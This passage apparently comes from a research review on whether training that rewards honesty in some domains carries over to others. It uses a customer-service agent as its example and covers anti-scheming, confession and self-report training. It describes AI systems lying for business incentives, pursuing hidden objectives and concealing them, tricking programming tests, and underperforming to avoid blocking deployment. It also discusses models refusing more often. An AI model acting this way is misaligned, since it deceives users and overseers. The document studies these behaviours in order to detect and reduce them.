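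More varied training tasks might make reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. If the company extends its penalty to more domains but leaves some unpenalized, the extra variety could favour reward-seeking as well as honesty. Where the penalty reliably covers every training prompt, honesty and reward-seeking lead to the same answers, so the reward does not favour either.

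A second argument starts from the persona selection model, a hypothesis from researchers at Anthropic that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text and that later training selects among them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* takes this to mean that training on specific answers tends to affect a model's persona well beyond the topic of those answers. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests that training may reinforce the features a model uses to simulate a character along with the words it produces, because those features sit between the prompt and the features that choose each word. If the agent's truthful answers about refunds come from simulating an honest clerk, rewarding them may strengthen that simulation and so make its answers about insurance more honest too.

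The character argument leads to different predictions for unseen and unpenalized domains. Suppose 60% of the agent's answers come from an honest character, 30% from a habitual liar and 10% from an opportunist who lies only where nobody checks. Training only on refunds, with a heavy penalty for lying, removes the liar. The honest character and the opportunist give the same answers about refunds, so their ratio stays at six to one, and lying about insurance falls from 40% to 14%. If training also includes insurance claims with no penalty for lying, the opportunist earns the most reward and, with enough training, comes to give all the answers, so the agent lies about every insurance claim.

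Some evidence suggests that traits can spread through examples that don't obviously display them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why filtering bad examples out of supervised fine-tuning data often fails to remove unwanted traits. They studied Google's Gemini models, looking at traits that included confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For both of these, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the example answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. They list persona selection as one of seven possible explanations for such failures, but don't know which properties of the data carry the traits. These results support the character argument only indirectly, because the models were imitating answers rather than responding to penalties.

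### Looking for a narrow solution

The most direct tests of whether training changes behaviour broadly or narrowly involve harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, a finding called emergent misalignment. If a model could learn to behave badly only on the kind of task it was trained on as easily as it learns to behave badly in general, some ways of training on the same data should produce that narrower behaviour.

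Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varying how the learning rate changed over time. A narrow solution would have shown up as a run that fitted the financial data at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on other questions. None of the 29 learning-rate schedules produced such a run. The better a model fitted the harmful advice, the worse it generally behaved elsewhere. This fits the idea that broad solutions are easier to reach, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and the runs may all have found the same solution. Nothing in the data rewarded limiting the bad advice to finance, whereas unpenalized insurance prompts would reward the agent for limiting its honesty to refunds.

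Broad learning still has limits, which seem to depend on how similarly the model represents the prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran 822 chatbot prompts through models before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's internal activations were from the average for the harmful training prompts. The closer a prompt was to that average, the worse the fine-tuned model tended to answer it. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models without the fine-tuning. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the layer with the strongest correlation, so predictions for single prompts would probably be less accurate.

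The format of the training content also mattered. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, the rate of misaligned answers to general questions fell by 52.5% on average.

They also argue against the character explanation. Models that they instructed to act evil behaved badly on near and distant prompts alike, with an average correlation of only −0.08. But the correlation varied widely, from −0.66 for one model to +0.69 for another. A defender of the character explanation could also reply that prompts resembling the training data evoke the learned character more strongly. Internal directions associated with misalignment didn't always match across datasets, which is further evidence against a single evil character. Removing a model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in a model trained on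 insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

If honesty spreads in the same way, the company could estimate the spillover before training by measuring how close insurance prompts are to refund prompts inside the model. Whether it does is very uncertain, because Li and colleagues scored answers for general harmfulness rather than lying, and used only supervised fine-tuning.

Other studies cast doubt on how stable the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length explained much of the recovery. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. An experiment on honesty could go wrong in the same way if truthful answers about refunds were consistently longer than lies.

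### The case for narrow learning

An agent can usually tell a refund request from an insurance claim within a few words, and the two also involve different tools and records. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 task sequences and tested them in over 250 new environments. They found that how the agents generalized depended in large part on salient features of the environment. For a customer-service agent, the topic of a conversation may well be more salient than the difference between a lie and the truth. The effect of format in Li and colleagues' experiments also suggests that models pick up on such surface differences.

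In an unpenalized domain, reward pushes the agent to use these cues, because the policy that earns the most reward is honest about refunds and lies about insurance. The experiments on emergent misalignment mostly lack this pressure. The closest equivalent is interleaving, in which researchers mix harmless examples from other tasks into the harmful ones to stop the bad conduct from spreading. Studies disagree on whether it works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to how the models were tested, because longer test prompts substantially changed how misaligned the same models appeared. Even if interleaving clearly worked, the result would be only partly relevant, because interleaving shows the model good examples on other tasks, whereas unpenalized reinforcement learning rewards any answer that scores well, including lies.

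Experiments on conditional misalignment, where bad conduct reappears only when a prompt resembles the training context, show that models can learn to behave differently depending on such cues. However, OpenAI has reported that training good conduct in some domains improved it in others. A company that wants honesty to carry over could remove some of the cues by using the same layout and tools in conversations the penalty covers and those it doesn't. It can't remove the subject matter, because the agent needs it to answer the question.

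## Experiments that reward honest conduct in some domains and test others

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, provides the broadest evidence that good conduct can spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in a small part of its training. The model then outperformed a control on most of their tests, including tests on subjects where they had not rewarded those traits. This is indirect evidence about honesty penalties, because they rewarded good conduct rather than penalizing lies, and honesty was only one trait among many.

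### A small share of the training data

The researchers had a language model write the training conversations, each from a description of one of 15 traits and one of 12 domains, such as medicine, law or creative writing. They steered it toward situations with competing interests or uncertain facts, where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about curcumin for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the model supposedly cited earlier. A good answer retracts the claim, invents no new citations and offers only evidence the user can check.

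Three of the traits concern honesty fairly directly: truthfulness, openness about one's assumptions and uncertainty, and completing a task without quietly breaking its rules. Others, such as staying calm in a conflict or fitting useful advice into a short answer, have little to do with honesty.

These conversations replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix. The control model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power, but on the standard mix alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the control scored 0.406 out of 1 and the model trained on the modified mix scored 0.607. On truthfulness alone, they scored 0.371 and 0.542.

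Both models then took 53 evaluations unrelated to the trait conversations. The trained model did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points on a 100-point scale. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant. Dividing 9.1 by the 20.1-point gain on the trained traits gives 0.45. This is only a loose equivalent of the spillover ratio, because the evaluations use different scoring methods and many measure something other than lying, such as the quality of medical advice.

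The trained model beat the control on DeceptionBench, which tests deceptive behaviour in realistic scenarios, and on MASK, the honesty benchmark of Ren and colleagues. But Jagadeesh and colleagues don't name the nine evaluations on which it did not improve, and some of those may also test for deception.

A control run used the same conversations but rewarded the model for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on the reward, not just the subject matter of the conversations. The comparison also makes it somewhat less likely that the gains came from chance differences between training runs. The study's error bars don't cover those differences because they reflect only the sampling of test questions.

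It is harder to tell whether the tests covered unseen or unpenalized domains. The test questions were new to the model, but the other 95% of its training probably included some of the same kinds of task, such as programming, with no reward for the traits. If deception sometimes earned reward there, those domains were unpenalized rather than unseen. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't say how often it did. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition might help measure this.

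In the customer-service example, if coverage falls from 25% to 5%, the penalty weight must rise from 5 to 25 to stop a shared tendency to lie. Gains from so small a share of the data suggest that deception was rewarded much less often in the rest of OpenAI's mix than in the example. Alternatively, the 200 steps of training may have ended long before the model reached the policy with the highest reward.

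### Training on health alone

In a stricter test, the researchers filled the whole 5% with health conversations. The resulting model did better than the control on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen gains and one loss were significant. Higher scores in this table mean better conduct.

| Test outside health | Control | Trained on health conversations |
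|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Chain-of-thought deception | 0.595 | 0.663 |

The gain on general misalignment could easily be chance, while the other three were significant. The last test, whose name refers to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought), bears most directly on lying. Jagadeesh and colleagues were surprised at first that the effect spread from health to other subjects, they write in a blog post about the study. OpenAI had also noticed that its models with a lot of health data did especially well on tests of alignment and safety.

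The researchers also tried the reverse, leaving health and science out of the trait conversations. The resulting model still improved on ten evaluations of physical and mental health, some of which use grading criteria written by physicians. Most of these evaluations reward accurate and careful advice, so they provide weaker evidence about lying.

For both models, the trait reward did not cover the test domains. Neither run deliberately rewarded lying outside the covered domain, so neither shows whether a model would stay honest where lying is rewarded.

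### Honest answers and refused questions

Part of the improvement came from more frequent refusals. Across the alignment evaluations, the model trained on all 12 domains refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the control. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether refusals explained the gains by comparing the models only on prompts that both had answered. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average, so they conclude that refusals cannot explain the broader improvement. That seems right for the evaluations as a whole, but the results on deception are much weaker.

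| Test | Refusals, control | Refusals, trained model | Gain where both answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, a trained trait | 2.1% | 3.2% | 16.7 points |
| Chain-of-thought deception | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.3 points |
| Multimodal deception | 8.3% | 15.9% | 1.1 points |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | 0.2 points |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | 7.2 points |

Seven of the 20 evaluations measure traits the researchers had trained, and these improved by 20 points on average. The other 13 improved by 6 points on average, and the four deception tests among them improved by 2. By this measure, the spillover ratio for deception is about 0.1.

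That figure may be too low. When a tool is broken, declining to report a result can be the honest response, and a classifier might label it a refusal. If the trained model declined mainly where it would otherwise have lied, dropping those prompts would hide an improvement. Still, the company in the example would want to know whether its agent was answering honestly or refusing to answer. An agent that refuses to discuss insurance claims instead of lying about them has improved, but it is not much more useful to a patient with a valid claim.

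The breakdown leaves out DeceptionBench, MASK (where evasion counts as not lying), and the model trained on health alone. Its 6.8-point gain on chain-of-thought deception is the study's best single piece of evidence for spillover, but the gain could come largely from extra refusals.

### Tests of scheming

Two of the tests in the table, anti-scheming and deceptive tool use, come from an earlier attempt to train against deception more directly. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through a written safety specification before it answers.

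This kind of training could also carry over in a different way, through a general rule that the agent consults. A rule against deceiving people applies to insurance as much as to refunds, so an agent that consults it while handling a claim doesn't need earlier practice on claims. But the rule helps only if the agent consults it and then follows it even when lying would benefit it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the paper on that work, shows, in Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary, that models may pursue undesirable goals internally, including by deliberately underperforming, while appearing aligned from the outside. This makes the result of the training harder to measure.

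Their own model had no trait training on tool use, but it improved on both tests. In an analysis that also covered the models' reasoning, the rate of misaligned conduct on the anti-scheming test at the end of training was 68.0% for the control and 39.4% for the trained model. On deceptive tool use, the rate was 91.3% for the control and still 67.8% for the trained model.

The large fall on the anti-scheming test is hard to reconcile with the gain of only 0.2 points on prompts that both models answered. The trained model may have refused mainly in the situations where the control schemed, which would make its conduct safer but not more honest.

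The researchers also checked whether the model had merely become better at hiding its misconduct. They gave a second model the conversation, including the written reasoning, and scored how well it separated bad conduct from good by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of good cases it cleared. The remaining misconduct was, if anything, easier to detect. The score rose from 0.740 for the control to 0.907 for the trained model on the anti-scheming test, and from 0.858 to 0.888 on deceptive tool use.

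### Did the model recognize the tests?

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then, so honesty could seem to have spread when the model had only become better at recognizing tests. To check for this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at the 16 evaluations that use prompts from real users. The trained model did better on 14 of them, so the improvement extends beyond artificial tests.

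The average gain was much smaller on the evaluations based on real use, at 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. Test recognition could explain some of that gap. The prompts could also explain some of it, since ordinary users rarely put a model under the pressure that artificial tests are designed to create, which leaves less bad conduct to remove. The researchers accept that their evidence doesn't rule out test recognition.

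The trained model was also more capable than the control. It scored 76.2% against the control's 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 30.5% against 23.4% on a demanding test of software engineering. Some alignment tests partly measure skill, so a more capable model could score higher on them without being any less willing to deceive.

### How much of honesty is shared

The earlier calculations gave opposite answers for a policy with a single tendency to lie across domains and a policy that treats each domain separately. Jagadeesh and colleagues provide some evidence on where real models fall between these two cases. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found that models that did well on one evaluation tended to do only slightly better on the others. The average rank correlation was 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after they removed the effect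 of general capability.

A single factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation between models, compared with the 15.3% to 20.8% expected from shuffled data. Scores on different alignment tests therefore seem to be partly related, although most of the variation is specific to particular tests. The exact figures mean little because there were so few models, all from one company.

The researchers suspect that the shared part is a persona, as described by the persona selection model, and that reinforcement learning can entrench a good one. As evidence, they report that prefixing health questions with an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the control's average score by 25 points and the trained model's by 12. An instruction to act as a careful adviser raised both scores by about 9 points, so the trained model had not simply stopped responding to such prompts. But its training included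 health conversations, so it might have learned to resist bad medical instructions specifically.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing an unpenalized domain. They fine-tuned the trained model on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a medical test graded with physicians' criteria, fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 drop for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. On the general misalignment test, its score fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model.

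Rewarding good conduct thus gave little protection in the domain where the researchers later trained bad conduct, but it seemed to keep the bad conduct from spreading to other domains. If honesty works the same way, rewarding lies about insurance could destroy any honesty that had spread there from refunds, while leaving honesty about refunds mostly intact. The comparison is imperfect because the bad training came after the good training instead of alongside it, and used imitation rather than reward. The researchers also note that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same protective effect, because the comparison model had received none.

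### An open replication

OpenAI did not release its training environments or data, so outsiders could not easily check the result. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiments with open models and published their code, data and trained models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 sampled answers per prompt, for a total of 51,200 answers.

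The core results also held for this model. Its trait scores rose in domains that the trait reward did not cover, it improved on separate alignment benchmarks, and it became harder to steer with harmful personas. The ordinary part of the training used tasks with checkable answers, including medical exam questions, so it probably gave the model little reason to lie.

The effect was much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien offer two likely reasons. Their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models much, and newer models may already behave well enough to leave little room for improvement.

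Both explanations imply that the trait training barely worked on those models even in the domains it covered. If so, there was little improvement to spread, and the weak results are not evidence against spillover. A large gain on the trained traits with almost none elsewhere would be. Anyone repeating the experiment should report gains both on the trained traits and elsewhere, because a weak benchmark result alone could mean either that the training failed or that its effects didn't carry over.

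### Customer-service agents trained to pay what they owe

KnownLieBench, the benchmark of customer-service agents, is the closest real counterpart to the company in the example. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that models given a business incentive but no instruction to lie differed widely in how often they lied. GPT-5.5 never lied in the scored conversations, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of them. The models also differed in which domains they lied in most, which fits the weak correlations between OpenAI's alignment scores.

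The researchers also used the benchmark to train models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that lied in about half of its test conversations. They tried two signals of good conduct. One was based only on the agent's final action, such as whether it issued the refund, and not on what it had told the customer. The other was an AI judge's verdict on whether the agent had lied. They used these signals in three ways: fine-tuning on the best of several conversations, training the model to prefer better conversations to worse ones (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and GRPO.

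| Training method | Signal | Lying before | Lying after | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best conversations | Final action | 51% | 40% | −11 points (−18 to −3) |
| DPO | Final action | 51% | 45% | −5 points (−14 to +2) |
| Imitating the best conversations | Judge's verdict | 47% | 45% | −2 points (−11 to +6) |
| DPO | Judge's verdict | 47% | 46% | −1 point (−10 to +7) |
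| GRPO | Final action | 51% | 49% | −2 points (−10 to +6) |

Only the first row shows a clear fall in lying. In one test case, a customer had received a charging station without its power adapter and asked for a refund to a card. Before training, the model reasoned that it should give a refund "without giving in to their request" and invented a rule that closing an account meant a refund in store credit. After training, it refunded the card and did not lie. The model's knowledge of what customers were owed stayed about the same, so the fall in lying probably does not reflect a better grasp of the policies.

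A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, went from lying in 21% of conversations to 17% or 18%, depending on the method, but the uncertainty was wide enough that this could be chance. The clear result for Llama also needs some caution. Five matching experiments trained Llama to favour the company, and none clearly increased lying. Even if none of the ten runs had any effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one interval excluded zero, assuming the results were independent.

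The study's training conversations came from all eight domains, and its test cases were new cases from those same domains, so it does not test spillover between domains. It measures, for example, whether honesty generalizes to a new refund dispute after training on other refund disputes, which is the easiest kind of carry-over. In the runs that favoured honesty, lying did not earn a reward in any domain.

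The benchmark could still support a direct test. Researchers could train on seven domains and hold out debt collection, the only one in which the agent tries to obtain money that the customer doesn't owe. False claims about policy appear in only 48% of the lies about debt, compared with 82% to 96% in the other domains, and pressure on the customer is more common. A second version could include debt collection in the training and reward the agent for collecting money it isn't owed. Using the same cases, the first version would measure carry-over to a domain the agent hasn't seen in training, and the second would measure carry-over to one where lies aren't penalized. Both would need many repetitions because each domain has so few cases.

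### Why a reward may spread differently from a penalty

In the KnownLieBench runs, rewarding the right action reduced lying more clearly than selecting conversations without lies. This may be partly because keeping only the lie-free conversations changed the training examples less. The judge found no lie in 70% of the untrained model's conversations, while about 49% ended with the customer getting what they were owed.

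Another, more general reason may be that a bonus for telling the truth and a deduction for lying have different effects once the agent has a third option. If the agent can only lie or tell the truth, and the checker never makes a mistake, a bonus of 2 for the truth has exactly the same effect under GRPO as a deduction of 2 for a lie, because adding the same amount to every score in a group changes nothing.

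Suppose the agent writes four replies to a shopper who is owed a refund. One is a lie that earns a task reward of 1. The other three, an evasive reply and two truthful ones, earn no task reward. The table shows how each reply scores relative to the group average.

| Reply | With a deduction of 2 for the lie | With a bonus of 2 for disclosing the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| "Let me look into that" | +0.25 | −1.25 |
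| Truth, each of two replies | +0.25 | +0.75 |

The penalty encourages evasion as much as honesty, so evasion is one habit that could spread to insurance. The bonus discourages evasion and encourages the agent to tell customers what they are owed. The difference between the two may be smaller in practice. OpenAI's criteria rewarded useful answers, yet the model still became more likely to refuse.

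A reward for good conduct can also cover questions that a lie checker can't. A grader doesn't need to know whether the curcumin trial exists to reward a model for withdrawing a claim it can't support. The company could reward its agent for quoting the insurance clause behind each decision, even before the company has the records to check whether the decision is right. Habits such as citing evidence or admitting uncertainty may also transfer more easily than avoiding particular false statements about refunds. The risk is that the agent learns to look careful to the grader by quoting real clauses that don't apply.

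Like a penalty, though, a reward that applies only to refunds leaves the incentive to lie about insurance unchanged.

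## Experiments that train models to admit falsehoods

If the company can't stop its agent from lying about insurance, it could still try to detect the lies. It could train the agent to admit falsehoods on a subject where the truth is easy to establish, then question it about the claims it has handled. Several research groups have trained models to admit falsehoods in a narrow format, such as wrong answers to quiz questions, and then tested them on a different kind of deception. These groups used imitation or rewarded honest reports, so their results are only indirect evidence about honesty penalties.

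### From quiz questions to secret instructions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, introduced a method called self-report fine-tuning. They turned each of 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects into two short conversations, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers falsely. In both conversations, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant answers honestly. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate both of the assistant's turns in these 770 conversations, so the model learned to give false answers to such questions about half the time and to admit them when asked.

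The tests were four tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns, in which the model did a job for a user while following instructions to pursue a hidden objective. In one, it booked flights for conference visitors but had to use only American Airlines, regardless of price. In another, it planned a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. The researchers also told it to keep the hidden objective strictly confidential. For comparison, they ran the same tasks without a hidden objective. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had one.

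They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that came from runs with a real hidden objective) and recall (the share of those runs in which the model admitted it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Half the runs had no hidden objective, so a model that always confessed would score only about 0.67. The trained model averaged 0.98, while the untrained model denied everything and scored 0.

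It was harder to get the model to say what its objective was. The researchers split each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten repeated interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks.

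This is carry-over to a distant, unseen domain, because the training conversations contained no secret objectives, tools or instructions to conceal anything. The effect depended on how the researchers asked. The model denied more when they opened with a free-form question instead of a multiple-choice one, and questions about whether it had done harm were the least effective at getting admissions. GPT-4.1 also had unusual room for improvement, since Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, disclosed up to 40% of the details without this training.

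### Which falsehoods the model practises on

The method doesn't work well without its odd step of teaching the model to answer falsely. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied as context, it revealed no details on any task, and its detection score fell sharply on two of them. This is probably because the model already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time, so the examples had almost nothing to correct. Training on the false answers alone cut that accuracy to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

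For the training to carry over well, the admissions also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues took very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer, and trained it to call that answer false and the correct one true. Most of the carry-over disappeared. When they reversed the labels, so that the model called its own wrong answer true and the correct one false, much of the carry-over returned. The MASK benchmark defines lying by what the model believes, so under its definition the reversed labels were the honest ones.

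A developer would hardly want to release a model that has practised giving false answers. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid that practice by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made. They asked it every question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, ten times, and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. They then built two training sets from the same questions. In one, the wrong answer to admit was an option the model never chose. In the other, it was an answer the model had given itself. (The terminology is a trap for anyone reading both studies: the follow-up calls the supplied answers "off-policy", while the original calls its own supplied answers "on-policy" because the model learns to produce them.)

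One test closely resembled the training. For 100 new exam questions, the researchers presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own, instructed the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether it had been truthful. The discrimination score is the confession rate after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones, in percentage points, so a model that confesses every time scores 0.

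| Model | Discrimination under pressure to conceal | Errors on questions the untrained model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4.1 | about 5 | 9% |
| Trained on supplied wrong answers | 48 | 48% |
| Trained on its own mistakes | 5 | 11% |

All three models confessed readily when nothing discouraged them. When told to defend the answer, only the untrained model stopped confessing. When told to conceal the mistake, the model trained on its own mistakes confessed no more often than the untrained one.

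The gap widened on two of the original hidden-objective tasks, in which the model poses as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address or get them to visit a link. The model trained on supplied answers came close to the maximum score when asked directly about a hidden objective, and was the only one that reliably revealed the objective under open-ended questioning. The model trained on its own mistakes scored far lower. A developer who tested its honesty only on questions like those in its training would have missed the difference.

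The last column of the table shows the downside of the training, which Chaurasia and colleagues measured on short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA, using versions of the models trained to answer in free form. The original model from *Spilling the Beans* had a similar problem, with 43% errors. The write-up gives the untrained model's error rate as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another, but either way the supplied answers caused most of the errors.

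These errors are worse than an ordinary loss of accuracy because many of them may be lies. GPT-4.1 could answer the questions before the training and probably still knew the answers afterwards. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on hard science and mathematics tests once they asked their model to reason step by step, which suggests that it kept its knowledge. The same training run seems to have taught the model to answer falsely, mostly on short factual questions and similar tasks, and to admit doing so across a much wider range of tasks.

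### Two explanations that failed

Chaurasia and colleagues first suspected that the model believes its own mistakes. Learning to call a sincere mistake false might then teach it to correct errors but not to admit lies. To test this, they built two more training sets from the model's own mistakes, matched for difficulty. The model had given the wrong answers in one set 13% of the time on average, and those in the other 65%. If belief were the obstacle, training on the less frequent mistakes should have produced more carry-over. The models trained on the two sets did about equally well at admitting a hidden objective, and both did far worse than the model trained on supplied answers.

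Their other idea was that the model had learned only to disown whatever it had just said, in which case it should reject its own wrong answers but not wrong answers from elsewhere. But both models rejected answers from elsewhere 89% of the time. The model trained on its own mistakes disowned its own answers more often than the other model (47% against 27%), yet its honesty carried over less.

The results may not fully rule out the belief explanation. An answer that a model gives 13% of the time is still a guess, and admitting a bad guess is different from admitting a lie. Only the supplied answers in the experiment, which the model never gives on its own, require it to state something against its own judgment. Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the model not believing an answer at all from the effect of the answer coming from outside, because both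 are true of every supplied answer.

Another possible explanation is that the training made the model less obedient, since in all of these tests it could confess only by breaking an instruction to conceal. Li and colleagues found that their training lowered the rate at which GPT-4.1 followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones from 72% to 61%, and they traced the drop to the practice in giving false answers. Training on the model's own mistakes instead might not reduce obedience, in which case the model might still conceal when told to. Li and colleagues doubt that reduced obedience is the main cause, and a drop of 11 points does look too small to explain a jump from 0 to 0.98. But the results would be much easier to interpret if the model could be honest without disobeying.

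All the results in the follow-up come from GPT-4.1, mostly from a single random seed. The model is also closed, so the researchers couldn't look for the cause in its activations. The contrast between 48 and 5 is large enough to take seriously, but a second model could give a different result.

### A separate report with its own reward

OpenAI's confession training uses reinforcement learning and does not require the model to practise falsehoods. After answering a user, the model is prompted by a system message to write a report. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or close calls. A separate reward model grades the report only for honesty. According to OpenAI, this grade never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model can earn reward for admitting that it cheated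 without losing any reward for the answer.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating. They argue that honesty is usually the easier way to score well on the confession, even if the judge can be fooled. On a hard programming problem, a model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking them, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. But it can easily show afterwards how it cheated. Even if a false denial fools the judge half the time, an honest confession scores higher on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

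The customer-service agent shows why the task reward and the report reward have to stay separate. Suppose a lie about insurance earns 1 in task reward and the truth earns 0. An accepted report also earns 1, and the judge accepts 90% of honest reports and 50% of false denials. With separate rewards, training favours lying to the patient and then confessing. If the company instead adds the rewards together and deducts 1 for every confessed lie, lying and confessing earns 0.9 on average, the same as telling the truth and reporting that. Lying and denying it earns 1.5, so the deduction would teach the agent to hide the lies it used to admit.

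OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on datasets that differed from its training data and were designed to provoke scheming, cheating, violations of instructions and invented facts. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all test cases. That total includes cases in which it behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

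It's less clear how much of this came from the training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. When the model had behaved well, its reports hardly changed. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to list the misconduct as a failed instruction, and less likely to say only that it was unsure whether the misconduct had happened. The change could reflect greater honesty or greater thoroughness. OpenAI attributes most of the remaining failures to confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions, rather than attempts to mislead. If the untrained model's failures also came mostly from confusion, its confessions contained little lying for the training to remove.

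The improvement also varied between tests. Confessions seemed to get worse with training on one test, which gives the model a reason to underperform by warning that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. In most of the failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

The judge doesn't need a definitive label for whether the model broke a rule, so developers can ask for confessions in every training environment, including those where they couldn't fairly penalize a lie. This could bring coverage of the confessions close to 100% without raising the low coverage of the answers themselves.

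### Fine-tuning models that were built to lie

Anthropic took a more direct approach in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, a study from November 2025. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, a digest of recent research, the study compared ways of getting the truth out of 32 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw, in this case some form of dishonesty, so that researchers can study it. The most effective was fine-tuning on honest answers to prompts that encourage deception, using data unrelated to the tests. It raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

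This study comes closer than confession training to showing that a model lies less. Some of the models had learned to lie about a particular fact, and training them to be honest about other things made them lie about that fact less often. The test resembles an unpenalized domain, because the researchers tested for honesty where earlier training had encouraged lying. But that earlier training had ended before the honesty training began, so the study doesn't show that the gain would survive a continuing reward for lying. Even without such a reward, nearly half the answers were still not honest.

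Models built to lie are also problematic evidence about lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many of them fail the basic requirement that a model verifiably believe the opposite of what it says. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have only memorized the sentence. The blog post on *Did you lie?* describes a survey of seven families of openly available models built to lie, most of which showed only limited evidence of a contrary belief. If some of Anthropic's models were like this, the fine-tuning may have erased a memorized sentence in them rather than a willingness to deceive.

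Any fine-tuning may also change a model somewhat, whatever the content. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training models on their own reasoning with either true or false conclusions, then testing them on unrelated matters such as topics censored in China. The training changed the models in the same way whether the conclusions were true or false. A rise in honesty scores is therefore more convincing when compared with a control run on dishonest data. The experiment with reversed labels in *Spilling the Beans* is roughly such a control, and the labels made a large difference there.

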